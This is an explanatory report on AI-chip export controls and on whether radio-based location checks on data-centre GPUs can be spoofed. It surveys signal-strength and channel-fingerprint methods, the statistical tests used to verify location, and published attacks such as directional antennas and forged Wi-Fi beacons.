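# Can radio-based location checks on AI chips be spoofed?

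## What a radio location check must prove, and against whom

A radio location check is meant to confirm where an AI chip is by measuring radio signals that travel to or from it. An AI chip is a graphics processing unit (GPU) or similar processor that companies install by the thousand in data centres to train and run AI models. The operator holds the chip and controls the site where it runs. The verifier, who may be a regulator, the chip's maker or an auditor, wants to know the chip's location, often from another country. Spoofing means making the check give a false location or identity. The operator has the opportunity to do this and sometimes a strong motive.

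### Why governments want to know where chips are

The United States restricts exports of the most capable AI chips, mainly to keep them out of China. Officials can review a sale beforehand, but they see little of what happens to the chips afterwards. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), described the usual smuggling route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports GPUs legally, relabels them and ships them to China, and then the shell company disappears. Grunewald said these shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000 that go straight into a data centre. The same article cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months.

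It is disputed how many chips are diverted in total. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). Two months earlier, the company had called the known diversion insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Nobody can settle the dispute by counting chips. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024) noted that export officials had no accurate and reliable way to learn where the chips ended up.

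The most immediate use for a location check is export control, and a later one could be verifying international agreements on AI, similar to arms control. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) made locating AI computing hardware the first of their three example policy goals, because a government that wants to limit large training runs must first know which machines could run them. They compared inspector visits with chips that report their own location remotely. Inspections could begin at once but require access to the building. Remote reporting spares the host country those visits but requires better protection against tampering than today's chips have.

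A location check also doesn't show who is using a chip. In his opening statement, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, complained of reports that Chinese developers remotely rent American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those chips would all pass a perfect location check. The Commerce Department addressed remote access in separate rules in November 2026.

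### The position in December 2026

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The bill would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI processors and to notify the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users, according to a Reuters summary carried by The Standard. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. Its sponsors then sought to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. By 11 November the Senate's version contained it, as The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported. Unnamed people cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* said that Scott, the last lawmaker whose agreement the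 sponsors needed for the final version, agreed on 3 December and that the bill had changed minimally. Negotiators had not yet released the text, and Congress had not yet passed it.

On 30 November 2026, before the vote, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud providers that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Customers can use this tool to verify the identity and location of their products for Commerce Department audits. The company said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that its staff would keep checking customer sites after delivery. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes Fleet Intelligence as a software agent that the customer installs on the server and that sends readings to a cloud service run by Nvidia, with cryptographic attestation on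 Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. It adds that Nvidia has not given a timetable or said exactly how it will establish location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) mentions communications latency, which would make it a timing method, but no other account confirms this. The largest deployment of chip location checking so far therefore depends on software that the operator runs and a method that outsiders cannot yet assess.

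It is unclear whether the industry considers the bill's requirements practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its requirements new, unproven and possibly unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could comply. Infobae reported that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account. The two statements may be compatible, since the bill is broad about what counts as compliance. One draft in the House Rules Committee's papers allows software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanisms, and its examples include periodic on-site audits, certificates that all chips are accounted for, and location checks by network ping. A radio check would fit that definition but would not be required.

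### Three families of method, and where radio falls

IAPS sorted methods for locating a remote device into three families. In an asset-reported method, the device works out its own position from outside signals, as a satellite navigation receiver does, and sends it to the verifier. In a topology-based method, the device reports which known landmarks it can detect, such as cell towers, Wi-Fi routers or internet addresses, and the verifier (or a service acting for it) computes the position from a map of those landmarks. In a delay-based method, a server at a known place sends a challenge and times the reply, and the delay sets a maximum distance to the device. IAPS gave typical accuracies of about 3 to 100 metres for satellite positioning, 50 to 500 metres for cell-tower positioning in cities, and 10 to 1,000 kilometres for timing over the internet.

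The order reverses when the methods are ranked by security. IAPS recommended against relying exclusively on asset-reported or topology-based methods, because attackers have a long record of defeating both. It cited a proof-of-concept attack on a topology-based method that cost one researcher less than $120. IAPS preferred timing, which needs no new hardware on the chip, and estimated that a software-only timing scheme aimed at smuggling would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Anyone who proposes a radio check has to justify choosing it over timing.

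Radio measurements fall into more than one family. A check that compares signal strengths or reflections at known transmitters is topology-based, whether the chip receives the transmitters' signals or they receive the chip's. A check that times a radio challenge and its reply is delay-based, over a distance of metres rather than an internet route. Recognising a transmitter by its hardware quirks fits none of the three families, because it identifies the device that sent the signal but not where the device was.

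The poor record of topology-based methods may be weaker evidence against a purpose-built radio check than the classification suggests. The weaknesses that IAPS listed lie mostly in public infrastructure: telephone signalling protocols with long histories of abuse, internet address records, and Wi-Fi names that anyone can broadcast. A verifier could instead use anchors, which are radios at known positions that it trusts and uses for measurements. It could install its own anchors at positions it has surveyed and have them exchange authenticated messages with the chip. This would remove the weaknesses that come from public protocols, but the signal would still cross a room that belongs to the operator.

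### The missing radio

Data-centre GPUs have no location radio today. They communicate through the circuit board and network cables, and servers do not need a Wi-Fi or satellite receiver to work. Any radio check therefore requires adding an antenna or module and deciding where to put it.

IAPS considered having the manufacturer put an antenna on the die, the piece of silicon that holds the processor. It judged that this would be feasible during fabrication but expected manufacturers to resist giving up space on a crowded chip. Metal enclosures and electrical interference in a data centre would also hamper reception. The radio module could instead sit on the circuit board, in the server, or in a box on the rack. Moving it farther from the silicon makes it cheaper to add to existing machines but easier to separate from the chip it is meant to locate. IAPS also did not favour short-range tags,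 like those in contactless cards and passports. They work only within about a hundred metres at most, so someone would have to place readers in every data centre beforehand. The scheme would also need universal agreement to use the tags and a secure way to attest the readers.

That objection applies to anchors in general. A radio check suits a known site whose operator has agreed to host equipment, or one where anchors outside the fence can pick up the signal. It is of little use for finding a missing chip in an unknown building, because no anchor will be within range.

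Radio positioning is also largely untried in AI data centers. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) lists verification of chip location among the field's unsolved problems. Most of what engineers know about radio positioning comes from phones, Wi-Fi equipment and sensors in offices and homes, and applying that knowledge to AI servers in halls full of metal racks requires inference.

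### What a radio receiver records

Engineers express radio power in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale on which a step of 10 dB is a factor of ten and a step of 3 dB is close to a factor of two. A figure in dBm gives the power relative to one milliwatt. A Wi-Fi transmitter with an output of 100 milliwatts thus runs at 20 dBm, and a receiver across a large room might pick up −60 dBm, which is a billionth of a watt. On this scale gains and losses along the route add up, so that a common model of the received power at distance $d$ is a sum:

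$$P_r(d) = P_t + G_t + G_r - L_0 - 10\,n\log_{10}(d/d_0) + X$$

Here $P_t$ is the transmit power, $G_t$ and $G_r$ are the gains of the two antennas in the direction of the path, and $L_0$ is the loss at a reference distance $d_0$, usually one metre. The exponent $n$ sets how fast the signal weakens beyond $d_0$. In empty space $n$ is 2, and each doubling of the distance weakens the signal by 6 dB. Indoors $n$ depends on the building. A corridor can guide the waves and bring it below 2, while walls and equipment can raise it to 4 or more. The last term, $X$, is shadowing, the extra loss (or occasional gain) caused by objects between the two radios, such as a row of racks or a concrete pillar. Several decibels of shadowing are normal indoors. If $n$ is 2, an unexplained 6 dB would double or halve the distance a verifier infers.

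Reflections complicate matters further. A signal reaches the receiver along many routes, one of them direct if nothing blocks it and the others by way of floor, ceiling, walls and metal cabinets. The copies arrive with different strengths and delays. Two copies in step reinforce each other, and two that are half a wavelength out of step cancel. At 5 GHz, a common Wi-Fi frequency, the wavelength is about 6 centimetres, so that shifting an antenna by a few centimetres can take it from a strong spot to a weak one. The combined effect of all the routes is the channel. At frequency $f$ it is

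$$H(f) = \sum_k a_k\, e^{-j2\pi f\tau_k}$$

where route $k$ has strength $a_k$ and delay $\tau_k$, with about one nanosecond of delay for every 30 centimetres of travel. The sum depends on frequency because a given delay is a different fraction of a wavelength at each frequency. It also depends on the position of both antennas and of everything that reflects. For someone who wants to send data this is mostly a nuisance. For someone who wants to recognise a place it is useful, since two spots in a building rarely have the same set of routes.

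Received signal strength (RSS) is the power at the receiver, usually given as one number per packet. Almost any radio can supply it. That number combines the effects of the whole channel, the transmit power and the antenna gains, so very different situations can produce the same value. For example, a weak transmitter nearby can produce the same RSS as a strong one farther away.

Channel state information (CSI) retains much more detail. A packet begins with a training sequence that the receiver already knows. By comparing what arrived with what was sent, the receiver estimates the amplitude and phase of the channel at each frequency and antenna. In 802.11n, a widely used version of Wi-Fi, a standard 20 MHz band has 56 usable frequencies, so one transmitting antenna and three receiving antennas yield 168 pairs of amplitude and phase from a single packet. A channel fingerprint is a stored measurement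 of this kind, used to identify a place. The enrolment is the trusted first measurement, with which the verifier compares all later ones. CSI is still an estimate, and it reflects the electronics at both ends as well as the room.

An emitter fingerprint is built from the traces a transmitter's hardware leaves in its signal. The crystal that sets a radio's frequency runs slightly fast or slow, and the amplifier distorts the signal a little, in ways that differ between units even within a production batch. A crystal with a tolerance of 20 parts per million may put a 5 GHz signal up to 100 kHz from its nominal frequency, which a good receiver can measure easily. Ideally the fingerprint stays the same wherever the radio goes, so it can help show which transmitter is on the air but not where it is. It also identifies only the added radio module, since the GPU itself transmits nothing.

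### Four claims that a check might support

"Location verification" can mean several things, and a design that supports one may be useless for another. IAPS listed uses ranging from confirming a known address to detecting that a chip has moved. For a radio check, it helps to separate four claims.

The most specific claim a location check might have to prove is that a particular chip is in a particular hall. A verifier would want this proof to check a registry of chips and their declared addresses, or to count the chips in a cluster large enough to train a big model. IAPS observed that detecting clusters becomes impractical once the error exceeds a few kilometres. Timing over the internet cannot place a chip in a single hall. The case for radio is strongest here, because signals between anchors and a chip vary over distances of metres.

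The claim that the chip is in this country is broader. It follows from the first claim if the verifier knows where the hall is. A short-range radio measurement places a chip relative to the anchors, so the country claim is only as reliable as the evidence for where the anchors are. If the operator can carry an anchor across a border along with the chip, the readings may look normal while the address attached to them is wrong.

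Much export enforcement needs only a weaker claim, that the chip is not in a named country. Good reason to exclude the forbidden territory is enough to support this, even if the chip's position is unknown. The difficulty depends on geography. IAPS gave the distance from Gdansk in Poland to the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad as about 100 kilometres, and from Qingdao in China to Seoul as about 600. A method with an error of 300 kilometres could tell Qingdao from Seoul, but not Gdansk from Kaliningrad. An anchor whose position is beyond doubt would work in both cases, provided the chip is really next to it.

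The wording of the Chip Security Act has shifted towards this weaker claim. The text the House Rules Committee (2025) received in August 2025 called for a mechanism "that permits location verification". The June 2026 version before the House Rules Committee (2026) called for reliable verification of whether a product "has been illegally diverted to destinations of concern". The final text may differ again. If something like the June wording becomes law, a check accurate to one hall would be more precise than the law requires, though auditors might still find it the most convincing evidence at sites near a border.

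Finally, a check might support the claim that the chip has not moved since some earlier date. The verifier needs a trustworthy enrolment and a later measurement that matches it, but no map. However, changes in the surroundings can alter the measurement even if the chip has not moved. IAPS raised this problem for network timing, where a new cable route can look like a relocation, and a new row of racks could have the same effect in a radio check. A match can also mislead if the enrolment was wrong. If the operator had already installed the chip in the wrong building when the verifier took the first measurement, a match would support only the claim that the chip is still there.

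When a chip fails a check because it no longer matches its hall, the radio data alone will seldom show whether it is next door, in a repair shop, behind a new cabinet or in another country. A passed check doesn't show that the chip will stay in place until the next one. A chip without power sends no signals, so methods that need a reply can't locate a crate of GPUs in a warehouse.

### Identity and place

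Each of the four claims begins with "this chip", but measuring a location does not establish which chip is there. IAPS likewise separated the two tasks within delay-based schemes, where one component estimates the position and another proves cryptographically that the replies come from the right device.

Attestation supplies the proof of identity. The chip contains a private key, a secret number that should never leave it. The verifier sends a fresh random challenge, the chip signs it with the key, and the verifier checks the signature against a public record. Modern GPUs already have this feature, Grunewald told Transformer, and developers have demonstrated it for AI security purposes on Nvidia's H100. A valid signature shows that whatever replied has the key. Scher and Thiergart considered protecting that key the main security issue for location attestation, because anyone who extracted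 it could make another device, anywhere, answer as if it were the chip.

An operator may not need the key, however. In a relay, equipment at the approved site forwards the verifier's challenge to the real chip somewhere else, which signs it in the normal way, and the equipment then sends the answer back. The signature and the radio measurements are both valid, but the signature comes from a chip abroad, while the measurements are of the equipment at the approved site.

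The added module widens this gap because the module and chip are separate parts. An operator might leave the module where the verifier expects it and run the GPU elsewhere. To rule that out, a designer has to tie the two together by putting them in one package that breaks if someone separates them, having the GPU's own key sign the radio exchange, or allowing so little time for the answer that it cannot have come from far away. A signature alone does not defeat a relay, because the relay passes the signature along. An emitter fingerprint does not close the gap either, because at best it shows that the same module is still transmitting, and the GPU may have been moved.

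### Who might cheat, and what they control

The level of security needed depends on the operator. IAPS used three classes of adversary, with terms from Aarne, Fist and Withers (2024). A minimally adversarial operator spends little on attacks and strongly prefers not to be caught. IAPS gave American technology companies as an example and thought basic security adequate for them. A covertly adversarial operator will spend substantial sums but still wants to avoid discovery. IAPS's examples were international shell companies and firms with suspicious ties to hostile governments, and it called for exceptionally secure hardware or software for this class. An openly adversarial operator, such as a rogue state or its intelligence agency, has large resources and does not mind being discovered. IAPS considered only provably secure mechanisms sufficient against this class.

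Chip smuggling falls mostly, but not entirely, in the covert class. The shell companies that Grunewald described disappear once the chips have gone, and a company that plans to dissolve next month has little to fear from being discovered the month after. Against such a company, a check that raises an alarm within hours is more useful than one that produces firmer evidence after three months. But an established cloud provider has a building, staff and further orders to lose, so even an imperfect check may deter it.

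Operators also differ in what they need to fake. IAPS contrasted a Russian company that runs a chip in Kaliningrad and wants it to appear in Gdansk with a Chinese company that might accept any apparent location outside China. The second company has many false locations to choose from if the verifier checks only that the chip is outside China, but it must imitate a particular hall if the verifier checks for the one recorded at enrolment. Either operator can also block the check and blame a fault, so a scheme needs a rule for missing answers as well as wrong ones.

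Whatever its class, the operator starts with considerable control over the conditions of measurement:

- Transmit power. An amplifier or attenuator after the radio raises or lowers the RSS at every anchor by the same number of decibels, without any change to the chip or its software.
- Antennas. The operator can turn an antenna, replace it with a directional one that favours some anchors over others, or connect it through a cable so that the signal leaves from a different spot.
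- The room. Racks, doors, metal sheets and absorbing panels all alter the channel, and shielding can keep out signals that the verifier expected to reach the chip from outside. A reconfigurable surface, which is a panel of electronically switched reflectors, allows the operator to change the reflections on command.
- The network. Messages between chip and verifier normally pass through the operator's equipment, where they can be delayed, dropped or relayed to another site.
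- Physical access. The operator can open the server, detach the radio module, probe the chip for its key and rehearse against identical hardware for as long as it likes between checks.

Few operators would use all of these. Changing the transmit power takes cheap parts and little skill, whereas extracting a key from a well-protected chip may take a specialist laboratory. The anchors are also partly exposed. An anchor inside the hall gives the verifier the best measurements, but the operator can reach it at any time between inspections.

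## Checking location by signal strength

Received signal strength is the cheapest measurement for a location check. The verifier compares each reading with the value expected from a radio at the declared position. The studies below concern vehicle networks, phones and office Wi-Fi, not AI servers.

### From power to distance

If the transmit power and the antennas stay the same, the path-loss formula shortens to

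$$P(d) = P_0 - 10\,n\log_{10}(d/d_0) + X$$

where $P_0$ is the power that arrives at the reference distance $d_0$. Engineers usually model the shadowing $X$ as a normal random variable with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$.

Suppose that $n$ is 3 and that a receiver one metre from the chip's radio would read −40 dBm. Each doubling of the distance then weakens the signal by $30\log_{10}2$, or about 9 dB. If an anchor reads −70 dBm, the signal has lost 30 dB, which corresponds to 10 metres. If a row of racks absorbs another 6 dB, the reading falls to −76 dBm, and a verifier who doesn't know about the racks infers a distance of $10^{36/30}$, or 15.8 metres. A reflection that adds 6 dB would instead reduce the estimate to 6.3 metres. At any distance, 6 dB of shadowing changes the estimate by a factor of $10^{6/30}$, about 1.6, in either direction.

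The error multiplies the distance estimate, so it grows with distance. The same 6 dB error misplaces a radio 2 metres away by about a metre and one 100 metres away by up to 60 metres. This is a reason to put anchors close to the chips. The operator can also cause this error by turning the transmitter down by 6 dB.

### Which end does the measuring

There are two ways to arrange the measurement. In one, the chip's radio module transmits and the anchors measure. The readings then come from equipment the verifier trusts, and the operator can influence them only by changing what the module sends or what lies in the signal's path.

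In the other arrangement, the anchors transmit beacons, short messages that identify the sender, and the module reports which beacons it hears and how strongly. This is cheaper because public Wi-Fi routers and cell towers can serve as the anchors. However, the operator has physical possession of the module that takes the readings. The module can sign its report with a secret key to prevent the operator from editing it afterwards, but the operator can still feed false beacons to the module's antenna.

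How an operator can spoof a smuggled chip's location depends heavily on whether the anchors or the chip measures the signal. If the anchors measure it, a chip in another country is out of range, so the operator needs a transmitter near the anchors to produce any reading. The chip's original radio module would work if the operator left it there and moved only the GPU. If the chip measures the signal, the operator can imitate the approved site's beacons wherever the chip is.

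### The statistical test

A verifier doesn't need to work out where the chip is, only whether the readings fit the declared position better than they fit some other position. Call the first possibility $H_0$ and the second $H_1$, and let $\mathbf{y}$ be the list of readings from all the anchors. The path-loss model gives the probability density of those readings in each case, and the verifier takes the ratio of the two:

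$$\Lambda(\mathbf{y}) = \frac{f(\mathbf{y}\mid H_1)}{f(\mathbf{y}\mid H_0)}$$

If $\Lambda$ exceeds a threshold $\lambda$, the chip fails the check. No other rule catches more cheats than this likelihood-ratio test for the same rate of false alarms, provided both densities are right. But "some other position" does not specify a single density. *Optimal Information-Theoretic Wireless Location Verification* (Yan, Malaney and colleagues, 2012) averages over all positions in a ring around the declared one. *Location Verification Systems Under Spatially Correlated Shadowing* (Yan, Nevat and colleagues, 2014) uses the position that suits the attacker best among those at least a set distance away. The second choice is more cautious and probably fits an operator who can plan ahead.

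With a higher threshold, the verifier wrongly accuses fewer honest operators but misses more dishonest ones. The 2012 paper proposed choosing the threshold that maximises mutual information, a measure of how much the verdict reduces the verifier's uncertainty about whether the user is honest. In one simulated case, ten base stations stood in a square 200 metres across, shadowing had a standard deviation of 5 dB, and the attacker was so far away that every station received the same power. With the threshold chosen this way, about 4% of honest users failed the check.

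Yan and colleagues favoured this criterion because the usual alternative requires someone to decide how serious each kind of mistake is, which they considered subjective. In regulation, however, someone has to decide how many wasted inspections are worth one detected smuggler, and a formula that leaves out that judgment may give a threshold that nobody would have chosen. The simulation also assumed that one user in ten was malicious. The share could be far lower among chip operators, in which case, with a 4% false-alarm rate, most of the operators flagged would be innocent.

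### What a change of power can achieve

An example shows what the operator gains by adjusting the transmitter. Anchors A and B stand 30 metres apart. The declared position is 10 metres from A and 20 metres from B, but the radio is really 40 metres from A and 20 metres from B. The readings below, in dBm, use the same exponent and reference power as before and leave out shadowing.

| Situation | Anchor A | Anchor B | A minus B |
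|---|---|---|---|
| Expected at the declared position | −70 | −79 | +9 dB |
| True position, normal power | −88 | −79 | −9 dB |
| True position, power raised by 9 dB | −79 | −70 | −9 dB |
| True position, 18 dB more towards A only | −70 | −79 | +9 dB |

Raising the power by 18 dB would correct the reading at A but make the one at B wrong by 18 dB. The best compromise is an increase of 9 dB, which leaves both readings wrong by 9 dB. No power setting changes the last column, because a change in power shifts both readings by the same number of decibels, and the shift cancels when the verifier subtracts one reading from the other.

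Yan and colleagues worked out the general case in 2014. Let $g_i$ be the difference at anchor $i$ between the average reading from the true position at normal power and the average reading expected from the declared one. If shadowing is independent from anchor to anchor, the attacker's best power increase is the mean of these differences with its sign reversed. The mismatch that remains is

$$D = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i (g_i - \bar g)^2$$

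where $\bar g$ is that mean. The false-alarm rate $\alpha$ and the detection rate $\beta$ then depend only on $D$ and the threshold:

$$\alpha = Q\!\left(\frac{\ln\lambda + D/2}{\sqrt D}\right), \qquad \beta = Q\!\left(\frac{\ln\lambda - D/2}{\sqrt D}\right)$$

Here $Q(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$. In the example, the differences are −18 and 0 dB. If $\sigma$ is 6 dB, $D$ is 4.5, and a verifier who accepts 5% false alarms catches this operator 68% of the time, or 42% if the verifier accepts only 1%. A power change alone therefore leaves a mismatch, but a verifier with two anchors in a cluttered building may well miss it. Repeating the measurement helps little, because the racks that cause the shadowing stay in place. More anchors would help, and so would an enrolment measurement at the real site, which replaces the model's prediction with an actual reading.

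The analysis also showed that, against an attacker who sets the power optimally, a verifier who uses only the differences between the anchors' readings does exactly as well as one who uses the full readings. The attacker can set the level common to all the readings at will, so that level contains no useful evidence. Absolute readings do better only when the attacker gets the power wrong, perhaps through not knowing what power an honest radio transmits at. A designer can therefore discard the absolute level and lose little, which also removes the need to calibrate the output of every radio module.

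Shadowing is less of a problem when nearby anchors share it. If the same pillar weakens the signal to both A and B, its effect mostly disappears from the difference between the two readings. If shadowing at the two anchors has a correlation of one half, $D$ in the example doubles to 9, and the detection rate at 1% false alarms rises from 42% to 75%. Yan and colleagues found in simulations that realistic correlation could double the detection rate. Correlation reliably improved detection only against attackers who had chosen their best position. Against an attacker confined to a particular spot, such as one building, it could raise or lower the detection rate.

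Those simulations covered a strip 500 metres long and 20 metres wide, with an exponent of 3 and usually three or four base stations. Attackers were easier to catch the farther they were from the position they claimed, but the gain became small beyond about 250 metres. The work was a mathematical analysis intended for vehicle networks, and it was checked by simulation rather than with real radio signals.

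A radio in the wrong place can also produce the expected readings. In the example, a difference of 9 dB shows only that the transmitter is twice as far from B as from A, which is true of every point on a certain circle. An operator who can put the radio elsewhere on that circle and choose a suitable power will match both readings. With a third anchor that is not in line with the other two, the model generally leaves just one false position on the floor plan. The false and declared positions are on opposite sides of the circle through the three anchors. A fourth anchor that is not on this circle rules out the false position.

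### A separate adjustment for each anchor

All of these results depend on the attacker controlling only its transmit power, which affects every anchor equally. The 2012 paper explicitly excluded an adversary who aims separate beams at separate base stations. Yan and colleagues argued that an attacker inside the network would generally be easy to identify because it could not set a different signal strength at each station. The 2014 analysis also excluded groups of cooperating transmitters.

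A chip operator has no reason to respect that limit. In the last row of the table, a directional antenna sends 18 dB more power towards A than towards B, and both readings match the declared position. The operator can get the same effect by raising the power in every direction and using absorbing material to weaken the path to B. An operator who can adjust the signal to each anchor separately can reduce every $g_i$ to zero. $D$ is then zero, the two densities are identical, and the test flags a dishonest operator no more often than an honest one, whatever the threshold. Additional anchors make spoofing harder, since each one needs its own adjustment, but they don't restore the guarantee.

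Cryptography does not prevent an attacker from weakening or amplifying a signal, because the message itself remains genuine. In *Attack Detection in Wireless Localization*, Chen, Trappe and Martin described both as attacks that traditional security services cannot address.

Spoofing would be harder in a real hall than the table suggests. Reflections send some of a beam's energy to anchors it was not aimed at, and metal racks reflect strongly. The operator would also need to know how strong a signal each anchor receives, although it could place its own receivers next to the anchors and practise adjusting the signal between checks. A reconfigurable surface could make some of these adjustments electronically.

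### Experiments in office buildings

In *The Robustness of Localization Algorithms to Signal Strength Attacks*, Chen, Kleisouris and colleagues measured how far crude manipulation shifts a position estimate. They recorded Wi-Fi signal strengths on two floors, one in a computer science building at Rutgers University (about 61 by 24 metres, with four anchors) and one in an industrial laboratory (about 69 by 44 metres, with five). They mapped signal strengths at 115 known points on each floor, and nine versions of standard positioning algorithms compared new readings with this map. They then raised or lowered the signal strengths in the recorded test data by 5 to 25 dB, either at all the anchors or at just one, and reran the algorithms.

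The error grew in proportion to the manipulation. The typical error rose by about 0.47 metres per decibel when all the anchors' signals were weakened equally, and by about 0.2 metres per decibel when only one anchor was affected. No algorithm's typical error suddenly became very large as the manipulation increased, and amplifying signals increased the error about as much as weakening them. At a few points, however, some algorithms placed the radio more than 30 metres from its true position.

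In a separate measurement, Chen and colleagues put everyday materials between transmitter and receiver, including books, foil, water, glass, metal and a human body. Each weakened the signal in a way an attacker could predict. They concluded that anyone could easily weaken the signal by 15 dB, and that very simple attacks would cause location errors of 6 to 9 metres. Errors of that size might make a chip in a data hall appear several racks away, but would not make a chip across town appear to be in the hall.

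These figures measure how much confusion an attacker can cause, not whether it can pass as a radio at a chosen place. The researchers did not search for a combination of changes that would produce a particular false position. Comparing the differences between anchors would also cancel their uniform attack, provided all the readings stayed above the receivers' detection limit. An operator who wants to fake a declared address needs a better attack, and can mount one because it can treat each anchor differently.

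One algorithm, based on a Bayesian network (a model of how the position and the readings depend on each other), withstood attacks on a single anchor better than the rest. When the reading from one anchor became implausible given the others, the algorithm reduced that anchor's share of the result from 25% to 15%. Some algorithms return an area instead of a point. Under attack, this area moved away from the true position and tended to shrink, in one algorithm by a lot. A verifier who took a small area as a sign of confidence would therefore be misled, although the researchers suggested that abnormal shrinking might serve as an alarm.

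In *The Directional Attack on Wireless Localization*, Bauer, McCoy and colleagues (2009) tested the more dangerous attack, in which the attacker chooses where to appear. They used a low-cost directional antenna in a real office building to attack a representative set of algorithms that work from signal strength. Earlier attacks had used transmit power to introduce errors. Bauer and colleagues said the main difference was that their attacker could influence the false position.

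They also built a detector for the attack and reported a high detection rate with few false positives. This suggests that a simple antenna does not perfectly reproduce an honest radio's readings, and that a verifier who looks for the difference may find it. It is unclear whether the detector would work against better equipment. Arrays of several antennas can shape their beams electronically, and Wang (2013) studied using this technique to spoof a location and to hide one. A commercial operator with months to prepare could afford such an array.

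### Forged beacons

When the chip measures the anchors' beacons and reports their strength, the operator can imitate each anchor and set the strength of each beacon separately. It can use one transmitter per anchor or a single transmitter with several identities, and it needs no special antennas. Comparing the differences in signal strength between anchors offers no protection against this.

The clearest evidence comes from Skyhook, a commercial service that located phones and laptops using other people's Wi-Fi routers. A device scanned for nearby routers and sent their hardware addresses to Skyhook, whose database returned the routers' known locations. The device then computed its own position from those locations. The system never checked whether a signal came from the router whose address it carried.

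Tippenhauer, Rasmussen and colleagues (2012), in *iPhone and iPod Location Spoofing*, used ordinary laptops to fake a device's location. At a place in Europe without Wi-Fi coverage, they broadcast the addresses of four New York routers, taken from a public database, and an iPod touch showed its position as New York. Using other addresses, they shifted the device's reported position by about a kilometre, from a university campus to the city centre.

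The same trick failed where genuine routers were within range, because the device picked up routers from both Europe and New York and could not work out a position. The researchers overcame this by jamming the genuine signals while broadcasting their own beacons on a free channel. The conflict between signals was therefore a useful warning only while the attacker let the genuine ones through. It also made sabotage easy, since one misplaced beacon could be enough to stop the device from working out its position.

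An iPhone was harder to deceive because it also estimated its position from cell towers, and it ignored the Wi-Fi position when the two were too far apart. The attackers could still shift its reported position by about a kilometre, within the error of the cell-tower estimate, but not to New York. Tippenhauer and colleagues noted that an attacker could also jam or imitate the cell towers, though they did not test this. The experiment is moderately encouraging for export control because it shows that a coarse second source can reject a false country, even if it can't confirm a particular building, provided the attacker doesn't interfere with that source.

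The attack also contaminated Skyhook's database, which the service updated using its customers' location requests. During the spoofing tests, the iPod's requests contained both the forged beacons and a real router that wasn't yet in the database, and the researchers were able to insert a false location for that router. Skyhook checked its data for age and consistency and rescanned outdated areas, but these measures didn't stop the researchers. A verifier who lets chips' own reports update the reference map would take the same risk.

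Most phones now combine Wi-Fi with satellite positioning, but this has not prevented spoofing. In *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services*, Liu and Papadimitratos (2025) spoofed the location used by current phone applications with equipment costing less than $50. They jammed the satellite signals and used a consumer router to replay recorded Wi-Fi beacons. The applications then relied on Wi-Fi, usually without notifying the user that the satellite signals had been lost. By comparison, IAPS had estimated that faking the satellite signals themselves would cost about $200.

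The researchers also carried out a coordinated attack that moved the satellite and network positions together to the same false place, so cross-checking them would not have helped. Even when the sources disagreed, the applications did not always reject the result. If the false satellite signals appeared to be of good quality, the combined position stayed close to the position they gave, whatever the Wi-Fi and cell networks indicated. A phone has to choose between conflicting sources because it must show its user a location, but a verifier can treat the conflict as a failed check.

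Liu and Papadimitratos proposed a defence that does not trust any source in advance. It computes many provisional positions, each from a different subset of the available signals and motion sensors, and looks for positions that disagree. In their experiments, this improved detection accuracy by up to 62% over existing methods, and it could often recover the true position during an attack. It assumes, however, that the attacker cannot remove every genuine signal or alter the software that computes the position.

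The first assumption is reasonable for a phone in a city street but much weaker for a chip in a building the operator owns. Shielding there can block signals from satellites, cell towers and neighbouring routers, leaving only the beacons the operator supplies. Digital signatures would stop the operator from forging beacons from the verifier's anchors. But the operator could still relay genuine signed beacons from the approved hall to a shielded room elsewhere and replay them at whatever strengths the verifier expects.

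## Checking location by the shape of the radio channel

A forger has to get far more right to fake channel state information (CSI) than to fake signal strength, because CSI contains dozens of numbers that depend on reflections in the room as well as on distance. A verifier that compares a new measurement with the enrolled fingerprint also doesn't need a path-loss model.

Zhang, Ardizzon and colleagues note in *Physical Layer-Based Device Fingerprinting For Wireless Security* (2025) that comparing radio channels identifies where a signal came from, not which device sent it. In principle, another radio in exactly the same spot would pass the check, so the verifier still needs attestation.

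### Why a few centimetres matter

Suppose the chip's antenna moves half a wavelength towards a wall. The copy of the signal that bounces off that wall now arrives half a cycle earlier. A copy that left in the opposite direction arrives half a cycle later, and one that left at right angles arrives at almost the same time as before. The receiver adds up all the copies, and because each has shifted by a different amount, the new sum is largely unrelated to the old one.

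A standard model due to Jakes assumes that the copies travel equally in all directions. The correlation between the channels at two points a distance $s$ apart is then

$$\rho(s) = J_0(2\pi s/\lambda)$$

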